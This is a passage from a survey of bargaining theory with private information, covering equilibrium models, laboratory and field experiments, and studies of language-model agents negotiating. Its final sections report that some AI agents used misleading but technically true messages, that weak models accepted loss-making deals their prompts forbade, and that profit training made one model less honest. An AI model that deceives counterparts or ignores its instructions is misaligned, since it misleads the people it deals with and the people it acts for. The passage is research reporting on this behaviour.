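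Konicki and colleagues prove that the method converges in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Bargaining is not zero-sum, because both sides gain from a deal, so the support for using the method there comes from experiments. These used about 2,000 test games derived from a card game, in which both players could also gain. The most a player could gain by changing one decision averaged about 0.01 or less, with payoffs of around 10. The method took longer to run than the ordinary method, but its running time was of the same order.

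Konicki and colleagues also tested the method on alternating-offers bargaining. Two players divide a pool of items. Each knows only its own valuations and outside offer, and can choose whether to disclose roughly how good that offer is. The program builds a simplified model of the game and expands it in steps, using an equilibrium of the current model to decide what to add. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium was not clearly better than Nash equilibrium for making that decision. Konicki and colleagues suggest that disclosures often left little hidden, so the players' beliefs about each other mattered little. A game in which the seller can never prove its reservation price would be a harder test.

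Using such a program on the running example would require restricting the parties to a list of prices, setting a deadline, and accepting the program's rule for beliefs after unexpected moves. If the program ranks two seller types as equally plausible after an unexpected price, the buyer treats them as equally likely, whatever its prior was. In the two-stage game with equal odds, different off-path beliefs support different prices from 500 to 560, but this rule would exclude all of them except 560, so the program would report only that price.

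## When the seller is uncertain too

In the running example, only the buyer is uncertain. The seller knows both reservation prices and q, the probability that the buyer assigns to a low type. In practice, the seller may not know how much the buyer has found out or how much the buyer would pay. Either kind of uncertainty can cause losses that the buyer's uncertainty alone does not.

### A seller who does not know what the buyer knows

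Suppose again that only the buyer makes offers. A buyer who thinks the seller is equally likely to be a low type or a high type bids 500. If the buyer has learned that the seller's reservation price is 300, and the seller knows this, the buyer bids 300. Trade is immediate in both cases. In *Uncertainty about Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining*, Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2005) showed that delay appears when the seller cannot tell which of these two buyers it is facing. In their model the seller makes the offers and the buyer's reservation price is hidden, so the roles are reversed here.

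An informed buyer knows that the seller's reservation price is 300, and an uninformed buyer does not. A low-type seller believes that the buyer is uninformed with probability 0.8. A high-type seller is certain that the buyer is uninformed, because only a low type has a reservation price of 300. These beliefs fit a common prior with probability 1/9 on an informed buyer and a low type, 4/9 on an uninformed buyer and a low type, and 4/9 on an uninformed buyer and a high type. The average surplus under this prior is 411.

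The proof assumes that the parties always agree almost at once when bids are frequent, and derives a contradiction in three steps:

1. An informed buyer must gain almost 500. Call its expected gain V. An uninformed buyer could copy its bids for a short while and then offer 500, which gains at least 0.5V + 150. Now suppose an informed buyer makes hopelessly low bids for some time. An uninformed buyer that did the same could hope for at most 400 afterwards, before discounting. If the wait is just long enough to make that worth less than 0.5V + 150, only an informed buyer could profit from it. The seller should draw that conclusion and settle for 300. So V is at least 500 × (0.5V + 150)/400, which is possible only if V is at least 500.
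2. An uninformed buyer can copy the informed one briefly, buy from low types at about 300, and then offer 500 to whoever is left. That gains it 400 on average.
3. A low type can refuse everything, as a high type would, until an uninformed buyer gives up and bids 500. That gains it 200 with probability 0.8, or 160 on average.

| Party | Negotiations out of nine | Least gain if there is no delay |
|---|---|---|
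| Informed buyer | 1 | 500 |
| Uninformed buyer | 8 | 400 |
| Low-type seller | 5 | 160 |
| High-type seller | 4 | 0 |

Together these come to 500 per negotiation, but there is only 411 to share, so some delay must remain no matter how fast the buyer can bid.

In one equilibrium that Feinberg and Skrzypacz construct, the informed buyer's bids fall over time. By their equations, when bids are very frequent, they start at 425 in this example and fall to 300 by the time discounting has reduced the value of any gain by a quarter. An uninformed buyer bids 500 immediately a little under half the time. Otherwise it copies the informed buyer until it switches to 500 at a random moment. A low-type seller also accepts the current low bid at a random moment. Waiting might bring it 500, but if the buyer does not switch, the next bid will be lower. Each refusal makes the uninformed buyer surer that the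 seller is a high type, and each low bid makes the seller surer that the buyer is informed. The delay wastes about 18 of the 411.

The proof covers only equilibria that meet two conditions. One is the intuitive criterion, which rules out attributing an unexpected move to a type that could not gain from it. The other is that once a party reveals its type, play continues as if that type had been the only possible one. Without such conditions, immediate trade can still be an equilibrium outcome. For example, if the seller took every unexpected bid as proof that the buyer was uninformed, an informed buyer could never use its knowledge.

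The delay also depends on the informed buyer being certain of the seller's type. If that buyer instead thinks a low type is 99 percent likely, then under the second condition the delay vanishes as bids become frequent, and trade occurs at close to 500. By the Coase argument, a buyer with even a 1 percent doubt ends up raising its bid quickly to 500 once the seller recognises what kind of buyer it is, so nobody gains by holding out until then. The result could therefore apply to a buyer who has seen a leaked document, but not to one with only a strong hunch.

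### Two hidden reservation prices

Now let the buyer's reservation price be secret as well. If it could be lower than the seller's, the parties do not know whether they should trade at all, and Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can then guarantee the right answer. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The two reservation prices are independent, and each party knows only its own.
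- Each price can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both parties care only about their average gain in money.
- Each party, knowing its own price, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away.
- Nobody outside puts in money.

Under these conditions no equilibrium of any bargaining game has the parties trade exactly when the buyer's reservation price is the higher one.

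The theorem can cover every set of rules because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any game, a mediator could ask both parties for their reservation prices in confidence, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the result. If a party gained by lying to the mediator, it would also have gained by playing the original game as if its price were different, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for mediators to whom both parties report honestly. This also covers bargaining with delay. If both parties have a discount factor of 0.8, a sale one stage late is worth as much to each as an immediate sale that happens with probability 0.8, so the mediator can reproduce the delay with a lottery.

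The mediator fails because getting honest reports requires outside money. Suppose both reservation prices are equally likely to be anything from 300 to 800. One way to get honest reports is to charge the buyer the seller's reported price and pay the seller the buyer's, so that neither can improve its own terms by lying. If the buyer reports 700 and the seller 400, the buyer pays 400, the seller receives 700, and someone else has to cover the 300 difference. The average shortfall is 83.33, which equals the whole expected surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no cheaper scheme exists.

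Without a subsidy, the best the two can do is trade only when the buyer's reservation price exceeds the seller's by at least 125. A simple game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson achieves this. Both sides name a price simultaneously, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller with a reservation price of 500 names 558.33 and a buyer with one of 600 names 541.67, so they miss a gain of 100. Overall, the game loses about 16 percent of the possible gains from trade.

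Efficient trade can become possible when any one of the conditions is dropped. In the original running example, the buyer's 800 is above anything the seller could want, so the ranges do not overlap and a fixed price of 550 is always efficient. Gaps in the distribution can also allow efficient trade. If the seller's price is 400 or 700 and the buyer's is 300 or 600, all equally likely, "trade at 500 if both agree" is efficient, but it stops being so if even a little probability is spread over the whole of both ranges. Earlier mechanisms by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet were efficient without a subsidy, but some parties who knew their own price would have preferred not to take part. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption about money and find that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are risk-averse enough.

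### What the dynamic models assume

The theorem implies that some gains from trade must be lost. How much is lost, and in what way, depends on how the parties bargain. Theorists have had to narrow this bargaining problem to solve it.

In Cramton's 1984 model, only the seller makes offers, and in the equilibria he selects, sellers with higher reservation prices ask for more. A seller with a low reservation price has a lot to lose from a refusal, so it asks a moderate price that reveals exactly what its reservation price is. As the reservation price rises, sellers ask more and sell less often, until the price is so high that no buyer would accept it. Beyond that point, a seller can distinguish itself only by waiting. In one of Cramton's examples, converted to the scale used here, the seller's reservation price is between 300 and 800, the buyer's is between 550 and 1,050, and the discount factor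 is 0.75. Sellers below 560 reveal themselves in the first round, those up to 635 in the second, those up to 700 in the third, and all the rest by the fifth.

In this model, the parties always trade eventually if there are gains from trade, but often only after a delay. When the ranges of possible buyer and seller valuations coincide and both sides are equally patient, at least 32 percent of the gains are lost, twice the loss under the best static procedure. The loss grows as offers become more frequent. Once a seller has revealed its reservation price, it soon loses its bargaining power for the reason Coase gave, so it waits longer to reveal it. As the time between offers approaches zero, delay uses up all the gains.

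In 1992 Cramton avoided this collapse by extending Admati and Perry's model, in which waiting proves strength, to two hidden reservation prices. Either side may make the first offer. Take a seller with a reservation price of 350 and a buyer with one of 500, each of whom knows only that the other's is somewhere between 300 and 800. At first neither makes an offer. Each grows more pessimistic as the silence goes on, because an opponent with more to gain would have spoken by now. With very short minimum times between offers, Cramton's formulas give this course of events:

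1. The seller speaks first, after discounting has removed about 26 percent of the value of a sale, and asks 500.
2. The buyer refuses, and waits until the value has halved again to prove how little it can pay.
3. The buyer offers 425, halfway between the two reservation prices, and the seller accepts.

Only 37 percent of the original value is left, but it hardly matters here whether the parties can make offers every day or every minute, and sellers with reservation prices above about 585 do better than they would in the simultaneous game. Cramton presents this as one of a continuum of equilibria, one form that rational bargaining may take. The extra waste is not inevitable, because Cramton reports a result of Ausubel and Deneckere that, without stationary strategies, a game with one-sided offers can come as close as one likes to the best static procedure.

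Other researchers got a definite answer by restricting the choices. In *Bargaining With Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1987), Chatterjee and Larry Samuelson gave each side two possible types and two possible offers. The equilibrium is then unique except in borderline cases, and a party with more bargaining strength is more likely to capture the gains. Their *Bargaining Under Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) allowed any offer. A similar equilibrium still exists, in which bargaining ends after a finite number of stages, but so do others, and Chatterjee and Samuelson could only argue that theirs was plausible.

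Watson (1998), in *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, computes the full set of payoffs that equilibria can produce, and bounds on the agreements, rather than a single prediction. In this model, each side's discount rate is private information. Watson finds that when each side is almost sure of the other's patience but cannot rule out a very different level, a party gains nothing from a slight chance that it is strong but can lose a lot from a slight chance that it is weak. Rubinstein's formula can therefore be unreliable even when the doubt is small.

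### Nearly knowing the other side's price

The models above treat the two reservation prices as independent. In housing or private equity they usually move together, since both depend on the quality of the thing for sale, so each party can use its own price to make a good guess at the other's. In *Alternating-offer bargaining with the global games information structure*, Tsoy (2018) shows that even a very good guess need not restore Rubinstein's solution.

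Suppose the seller's reservation price is somewhere from 300 to 500, the buyer's is about 250 higher, and each side can place the other's to within 10. Trade is always worthwhile. Now let the seller make an unexpected offer, and let every buyer respond by assuming the lowest reservation price that it still thinks possible. That moves each buyer's belief by only a few units, so it looks like a feeble threat. But it spreads:

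1. Buyers at the very bottom of the range become certain that the seller's price is exactly 300. A seller with that price does not know quite which of these buyers it has, so the Coase argument applies and its price soon falls. These buyers will therefore not pay much.
2. A seller slightly higher up may be facing one of these buyers, so it has to lower its price as well.
3. That lowers what the next buyers up are willing to pay, and so on to the top of the range.

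When offers are frequent, the seller ends up punished as harshly as if the prices were independent. This threat deters unexpected offers, so it can sustain very different bargains, including efficient ones that split the surplus unevenly and others that split it evenly after a long delay. Tsoy proves a folk theorem for the case where buyers' and sellers' reservation prices have the same range and the parties can see a public random signal at the start: any feasible average payoffs that leave neither side worse off than no trade can arise, however accurate the guesses.

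The order of the limits matters. Tsoy first makes offers frequent, then makes the guesses precise. If the guesses are instead perfect while the interval between offers stays fixed, the game is Rubinstein's. The two cases differ in what is common knowledge. In Tsoy's game, each party may know the other's price within 10, know that the other knows its own within 10, and so on for any number of levels, yet only the full range of possible prices is common knowledge. Feinberg and Skrzypacz needed just one level of doubt about beliefs to get delay, but they needed someone to be certain. Tsoy's parties are never certain, and the delay comes from beliefs at arbitrarily high levels.

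### Letting the parties propose a procedure

When only one side has a secret, letting the parties propose menus and procedures can make the outcome unique. Pęski (2024), in *Bargaining with Mechanisms*, extends the idea to secrets on both sides and finds that expected payoffs are still unique. The model departs from ordinary haggling in several ways:

- An offer can be any procedure, including arbitration or a deadline.
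- Once the other side accepts a procedure, both are bound by it, even if it turns out to be wasteful.
- Chance picks who makes the offer in each round.
- Neither side owns the good at the start. They are more like two heirs with one painting than a seller and a buyer, and the one who gets it compensates the other.

Each heir has two possible values for the painting. Pęski first proves a lower bound on each heir's payoff that holds for any discount factor. The bound is the heir's chance of being picked to make an offer, multiplied by the payoff the heir would expect from owning the painting outright and naming one final price to the other. Suppose one heir values the painting at 300 and thinks the other values it at 500 or 800 with equal odds. As owner, this heir would ask 800, sell half the time and keep the painting otherwise, for an average of 550. If each heir is picked half the time,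 this heir's expected payoff in the real game is at least 275.

The guarantee works because a party that expected less than the guarantee could refuse everything until its turn came, and then make an offer that the other side cannot refuse. By this Pęski means that, whatever the other side comes to believe, and whichever of its types are considering refusal, at least one of those types would do as well by accepting. The group of types that might refuse therefore shrinks until none is left. The offer also gives the party making it more than it expected, whatever the other side now believes about that party.

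These guarantees sometimes add up to less than the heirs could achieve together, but the remainder is at most 6.25 percent of the second heir's higher possible value. As the discount factor approaches 1, the whole remainder goes to the heir whose lower possible value is smaller. This determines both heirs' expected payoffs, though it may not determine how the favoured heir's gain divides between that heir's two types. The outcome is sometimes inefficient because the painting can go to the heir who values it less.

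As when only one side has private information, the result depends on acceptance being binding, so it does not cover families or firms that can always reopen a settlement. The proofs also require exactly two types on each side, and Pęski leaves open whether even the guarantee holds with more types.

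## Evidence from experiments, marketplaces and AI agents

Most laboratory tests use the game in which only the uninformed party makes offers, because it gives the sharpest predictions. The types with the most to gain usually settle first, as predicted, and offers move in the predicted direction after each refusal. But the theory has mostly mispredicted the size of the opening offer and how it changes with patience. Experimenters, like theorists, usually hide the buyer's value from the seller and let the seller name prices, so the roles below are the reverse of those in the running example.

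### Haggling in the laboratory

Rapoport, Erev and Zwick (1995), in *An Experimental Study of Buyer-Seller Negotiation with One-Sided Incomplete Information*, recruited 48 students at the University of North Carolina. The good was worth nothing to the seller. Its value to the buyer, which only the buyer knew, was a whole number of dollars from 0 to 100, each equally likely. The seller named a price and, if the buyer refused, named another. Each refusal multiplied both sides' gains by a discount factor of 1/3, 2/3 or 0.9. Every student played 18 games, half of them as the seller, and 16 of the students came back for two more sessions.

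The researchers compared the opening prices with Sobel and Takahashi's solution for evenly spread values:

| Discount factor | Opening price in equilibrium | Average in first session | Average in third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 44.9 | 45.8 | 38.2 |
| 2/3 | 36.6 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 0.9 | 24.0 | 60.9 | 55.3 |

In equilibrium, the seller opens at a lower price when both players are more patient, because the buyer can wait for a better price. The students did the opposite, and practice did not correct this. In the first session, two of the 48 sellers set their opening prices across the three conditions in the equilibrium order, and 23 set them in exactly the reverse order. By the third session, all 16 remaining sellers had the order reversed.

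Suppose the seller's reservation price in the mirrored game could be anything from 300 to 800, and the discount factor is 0.9. The buyer should open at 680, but a buyer who behaved like these students would open at about 495.

Other parts of the solution fit the data better. Prices fell after refusals, and in the first session they fell at nearly the predicted rate. With a discount factor of 1/3, each price was about 55 percent of the one before, as in equilibrium, and with a factor of 0.9 it was 81 percent, against a predicted 76. Buyers with higher values also tended to buy earlier. With a factor of 1/3, those who valued the good at 56 or more took the first price in 59 of 66 games, while those with values from 10 to 17 typically bought at the third price.

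Buyers accepted prices too early. Most took the first or second price that was no higher than their value. In the third session, with a discount factor of 0.9, prices fell by about 9 dollars a stage, and in 44 of the 48 games the buyer would have done best by waiting for the sixth price. These games ended after 1.8 refusals on average.

This impatience may explain why the sellers' opening prices moved in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Against a buyer who takes the first price below its value, a patient seller should start high and lower its price gradually, since each refusal reduces its profit only slightly. Rapoport and colleagues calculate that the best opening price against such buyers is 56 with a discount factor of 1/3 and 64 with a factor of 2/3. The same calculation gives about 76 for a factor of 0.9. The students opened lower than this, but their prices also rose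 with patience.

Sellers earned about 25 dollars a game on average at every discount factor, the same as their expected gain from committing to a single price of 50. In equilibrium, their gain would have fallen from 22.5 to 12.2 dollars as the discount factor rose from 1/3 to 0.9. Experienced pairs also agreed sooner than they would have in equilibrium. At discount factors of 1/3, 2/3 and 0.9, they averaged 0.7, 1.2 and 2.2 refusals, compared with about 1.2, 1.7 and 3.2 in equilibrium. They therefore lost less to delay and kept 73, 69 and 81 percent of the available gain, compared with 55, 64 and 76 percent in equilibrium.

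Rapoport and colleagues conclude that the rules the students followed do not fit any sequential equilibrium. The game has many equilibria because the buyer's value could be as low as the seller's, so a poor fit with only one of them might not mean much.

Reynolds (2000), in *Durable-goods monopoly*, kept the discount factor fixed and gave sellers one, two or six rounds to sell to either one buyer or five. In theory, a seller with more rounds should open at a lower price, but Reynolds's sellers opened higher. They then cut their prices over time, and many buyers refused prices they could have accepted at a profit, as the Coase argument requires. Average prices stayed below the best single price in every condition, so the sellers still lost some of their power.

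*A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning and Kloosterman, 2017) reviews several other attempts. In a 1995 experiment by Werner Güth, Peter Ockenfels and Klaus Ritzberger, each seller faced ten buyers, and prices were typically above the best single price even though some subjects had training in the theory. Timothy Cason and Stanley Reynolds (2005) ran the experiment closest to the running example, with a buyer who had either a high or a low value. Their sellers' opening offers hardly changed with the probability of a second round. They found that a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, matched some of the results.

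A 2001 experiment by Cason and Tridib Sharma, with one seller and two buyers, compared two settings. Opening prices fell as further rounds became more likely only in the setting where the seller knew exactly what demand it faced, and the theory predicted no fall there. Cason and Sharma had expected subjects to feel uncertain in both settings.

### Fairness as a second secret

The main objection to these tests is that the buyer's value was not the only private information. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People routinely refuse small shares, and they differ in how small a share they will accept. An experimenter can assign a buyer a value of 70 dollars, but cannot set or know how strongly the buyer dislikes unfair deals.

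The predictions could fail even if most subjects care only about money. A seller who would hate to sell cheaply to a buyer with a high value may refuse to cut its price, and other sellers can then profit by doing the same. The experiment no longer tests bargaining with one hidden value, because the seller's preferences are hidden too.

Rapoport and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully controlled what the students wanted. But a simple concern for equal shares does not explain their results well, because only the buyers could see how a deal divided the gain, and they accepted deals that left the seller with more. The researchers suspected that people think it fair for sellers to gain more than buyers. In an ultimatum experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and others, proposers demanded more when the experimenters called them sellers. Attitudes to risk are an even less likely explanation,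 since the same students would have to be cautious as buyers and bold as sellers.

*An experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning and Kloosterman, 2022) studies bargaining in which a concern for fairness is hidden. The figures here come from the 2017 draft. In each round, a proposer offered a division of 100 chips, and the responder stated the fewest chips they would accept. If the offer fell short, the chips lost 5 percent of their value and the proposer made another offer, with no limit on the number of rounds. A control group played the ultimatum game, which allows only one offer. The 236 subjects were students at the University of Virginia.

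The proposer corresponds directly to a buyer who makes all the bids. A responder who insists on equal payoffs is like a seller with a high reservation price, and one who cares only about money is like a seller with a low one. A proposer with a single offer can make a low one and gamble that the responder cares only about money. But a proposer with unlimited offers cannot commit to sticking with a low offer, so it should open close to an equal split even if few responders insist on equal payoffs.

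When chips are worth the same to both sides, the two games are hard to tell apart, because people often offer half in the ultimatum game anyway. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer. Equal payoffs then require giving the responder 75 chips, and the proposer in a one-offer game should do so only if the chance of a fair-minded responder is above three-quarters. These are the averages for the last five of ten matches:

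| Chips worth three times as much to the proposer | One offer only | Unlimited offers |
|---|---|---|
| Opening offer, in chips | 55.3 | 69.7 |
| Fewest chips the responder would accept at first | 36.1 | 71.6 |
| Proposer's payoff | 99.8 | 72.0 |
| Responder's payoff | 46.6 | 70.7 |
| Share of the gain realised | 80% | 95% |

Most pairs agreed in the first round, and about three-quarters of accepted offers were exactly 75 chips. The responders' demands are the best evidence that the Coase reasoning influenced play. They demanded twice as much when a refusal would bring another offer as when it would end the game. In the version with equal chips, opening offers were the same in both games, but responders still demanded 46 chips with unlimited offers and 28 with one.

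Fanning and Kloosterman consider this strong support for the conjecture, and it is the best laboratory evidence for it. Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to haggling over a hidden reservation price.

One difference is that the subjects knew which split was equal. In the running example, the price that splits the surplus evenly is 550 for a low type and 650 for a high type, and only the seller knows which one applies. Even when every payoff is known, people can disagree about what is fair. In a 1979 experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, pairs divided the chances of winning a prize that was worth three times as much to one of them. When the pairs could exchange free-form messages, their agreements clustered around two norms, equal chances and equal expected payoffs.

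Subjects may also have settled on an equal split without reasoning about future offers. With equal chips, a responder who wanted only money should have accepted 47.5 chips at once, because waiting a round for 50 is worth no more. Yet 57 percent demanded at least 50, compared with 20 percent in the one-offer game. Fanning and Kloosterman take this as a sign that people used rules of thumb instead of weighing a better offer against the delay. Subjects needed practice as well. With unequal chips, the average opening offer rose from 47 chips in the first match to 71 in the tenth.

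Few experiments hide the seller's reservation price from the buyer, as the running example does. In *Private Information and Dynamic Bargaining in Supply Chains*, Davis and Hyndman (2021) had people bargain as buyers and suppliers when the supplier's production cost could be private. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, their subjects agreed at high rates and with little delay. Davis and Hyndman attributed this to experience, institutional norms and communication, none of which is in the earlier sections' models.

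### Haggling outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers do not assign reservation prices and have to infer them from the offers and the responses to them. A seller who accepts 520, or asks 520 and would honour it, has a reservation price of at most 520. Refusals are harder to interpret, because a seller with a low reservation price may refuse 520 in the hope of getting 600 later. A refusal puts a firm lower limit on the reservation price only when the seller expects nothing better, for example when it rejects a final offer.

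Researchers can usually infer only a range of possible reservation prices for each party, which makes failed talks difficult to judge. If a buyer leaves after bidding 550 and the seller's last price was 600, both may have been willing to concede more, or there may have been no price that both would accept. To say how often bargaining fails when a worthwhile trade was possible, a researcher has to estimate how reservation prices are distributed across many negotiations, and the answer depends on the assumptions about why people refuse.

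Studying patterns in the offers themselves requires fewer assumptions. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining Theory and Widespread Evidence from the Field*, by Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, uses records of successive offers from seven settings: used cars, injury insurance claims, a television game show, auto rickshaw rides, housing, international trade tariffs and online retail. In all of them, people favoured offers halfway between the two most recent ones. If a buyer has bid 400 and the seller has asked 700, the next offer tends to be 550.

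Players in Rubinstein's game have no reason to split the difference, because refused offers do not affect the next one. Refused offers can matter when reservation prices are hidden, because they carry information. Keniston and colleagues show that splitting the difference can be part of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium when both sides have private information. But games of that kind usually have many equilibria, so this result does not settle whether people split the difference by calculation or by custom.

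The habit also creates an incentive to exaggerate. If the seller in the example asks 760 instead of 700, the halfway price rises from 550 to 580. Sellers with low and high reservation prices can both do this, so the price depends more on how much a seller is willing to inflate its opening offer than on its reservation price.

Fanning and Kloosterman cite a real market in which fairness may have driven prices. Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson studied workers on the platform TaskRabbit, where employers sometimes hired several people for the same job under separate contracts. When these workers were in the same place, the lower-paid ones often renegotiated, and those who did got exactly the highest-paid worker's wage. Workers in different places did not renegotiate. Fanning and Kloosterman argue that employers could not tell which workers would insist on equal pay, so they gave it to everyone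 who asked. Those workers had presumably learned each other's wages, though, so the case involves a hidden taste for fairness rather than a hidden reservation price.

### AI agents against an equilibrium benchmark

Language models can now bargain with each other thousands of times under fixed rules, which makes it easy to compare their behaviour with an equilibrium. Their behaviour shows how the models handle private information when they negotiate for someone else, but it is not evidence about people.

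*When LLM Agents Negotiate* takes its benchmark from *Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information* (Feng, Lai and Lu, 2015), in which a retailer with private knowledge of its demand bargains over a quantity and a payment. In the AI study, the seller makes the good for 30 a unit, the retailer resells it for 60, and average demand is either 80 or 40 units. The efficient order creates an expected surplus of about 2,161 when demand is high and 961 when it is low.

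A high-demand buyer does better by posing as a low-demand one than by revealing its demand only if it is impatient enough. If the buyer opens and both discount factors are 0.9, a high-demand buyer gains 1,137 by revealing its demand and 745 by posing. If the buyer's discount factor is only 0.4, it has less bargaining power and gains 338 by revealing its demand and 389 by posing. A low-demand buyer then has to order about 38 units instead of the efficient 40 to show that its demand is low.

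In the benchmark, the parties agree after 1.25 rounds on average. If the buyer makes the first offer, they settle in the first round. If the seller makes the first offer, a high-demand buyer accepts it, while a low-demand buyer rejects it and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max as the strongest from each company. The whole study had 9,840 negotiations. In the main experiment, each model bargained against a copy of itself under a limit of ten rounds:

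| Result | AI agents | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Rounds to agreement | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible surplus after discounting | 66.2% | 96.4% |
| Buyer's share when the buyer is the impatient side (0.4 against 0.9) | 40% | 13% |
| Buyer's share when the seller is the impatient side | 71% | 91% |

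The agents found efficient deals, but they took more than twice as long and divided the surplus more evenly than in equilibrium. The loss from delay is less certain than the number of rounds, because the discount factor was only a line in the prompt and a model could ignore it without consequence. When the researchers removed all mention of discounting, negotiations lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and the agents captured the same share of the undiscounted surplus.

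The agents used private information only partly as the equilibrium requires. Buyers who opened separated by type, with first orders averaging 78 units under high demand and 42 under low demand. Sellers who opened should have made an offer that sorts the buyers, but they asked for 60.5 units on average, which is roughly the average of the two possible demands and suits neither type. High-demand buyers sometimes posed as low-demand ones, but least often when they were impatient, which is when posing is profitable.

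As expected, the buyer's share of the surplus fell from 44 to 37 percent when the seller's prior probability of high demand rose from 0.3 to 0.7, because sellers held out for more. The exception was Qwen models, whose buyers took about 70 percent at every prior.

The weakest models also sometimes accepted deals that would lose them money, though their prompt prohibited it. One side did so in 19 percent of agreements in the lowest of three capability tiers, 0.6 percent in the middle tier and none in the top tier.

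### When the uninformed agent does better

A second study, *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), varied what each agent knew. Pairs of agents haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, each playing a copy of itself. In each of up to six rounds, both sides simultaneously sent a message and named a price, under the midpoint rule of Chatterjee and Samuelson's game. The buyer always valued the good more than the seller did, so a deal was always worthwhile, and the agents made one at least 97.5 percent of the time.

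When both agents knew both reservation prices, they split the surplus almost evenly. When only one of them knew both, the uninformed agent did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70 percent of the surplus as an uninformed buyer facing an informed seller, and 68 percent as an uninformed seller facing an informed buyer. All five models showed this pattern, to varying degrees. In the running example, a gap of this size would mean that a low-type seller sells at about 445 instead of the even-split price of 550.

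Uninformed agents gained because they opened boldly. They started near the favourable end of the range they had been given for the other side's reservation price, and in about two-thirds of trials the other side would have made a loss by accepting their first price, compared with 5 to 7 percent of trials with full information. Informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. Not knowing the other side's reservation price worked like a commitment to a tough position, much as in Thomas Schelling's argument that weakness can be a strength in bargaining. Among Rapoport's students, too, uninformed sellers earned more than fully informed buyers.

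The informed agents tried to mislead, but it did not help them. A separate model, GPT-5.2, rated their honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Prices mattered more than messages. When the researchers blocked messages between GPT-5.2 agents and left only the prices, the uninformed buyer lost about half its advantage and the uninformed seller kept most of its own.

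Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured these outcomes against an even split, not against an equilibrium of the game the agents played. The results they cite in which informed parties do better come from related games with different rules. Their study therefore shows that the agents did not profit from knowing more, but it does not show how much an ideal bargainer would have gained. They also suggest that the reversal may depend on the model and on the range of prices each agent considers possible. It did not appear in Qwen3-8B, a smaller model that they later trained to maximise its own profit.

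Training made that model bargain harder and less honestly. After one of the two training methods, the seller's average price was higher than the untrained buyer's reservation price, so on average the buyer paid more than the good was worth to it. A model trained to play both roles against itself closed fewer deals than before, and the prices favoured the seller.
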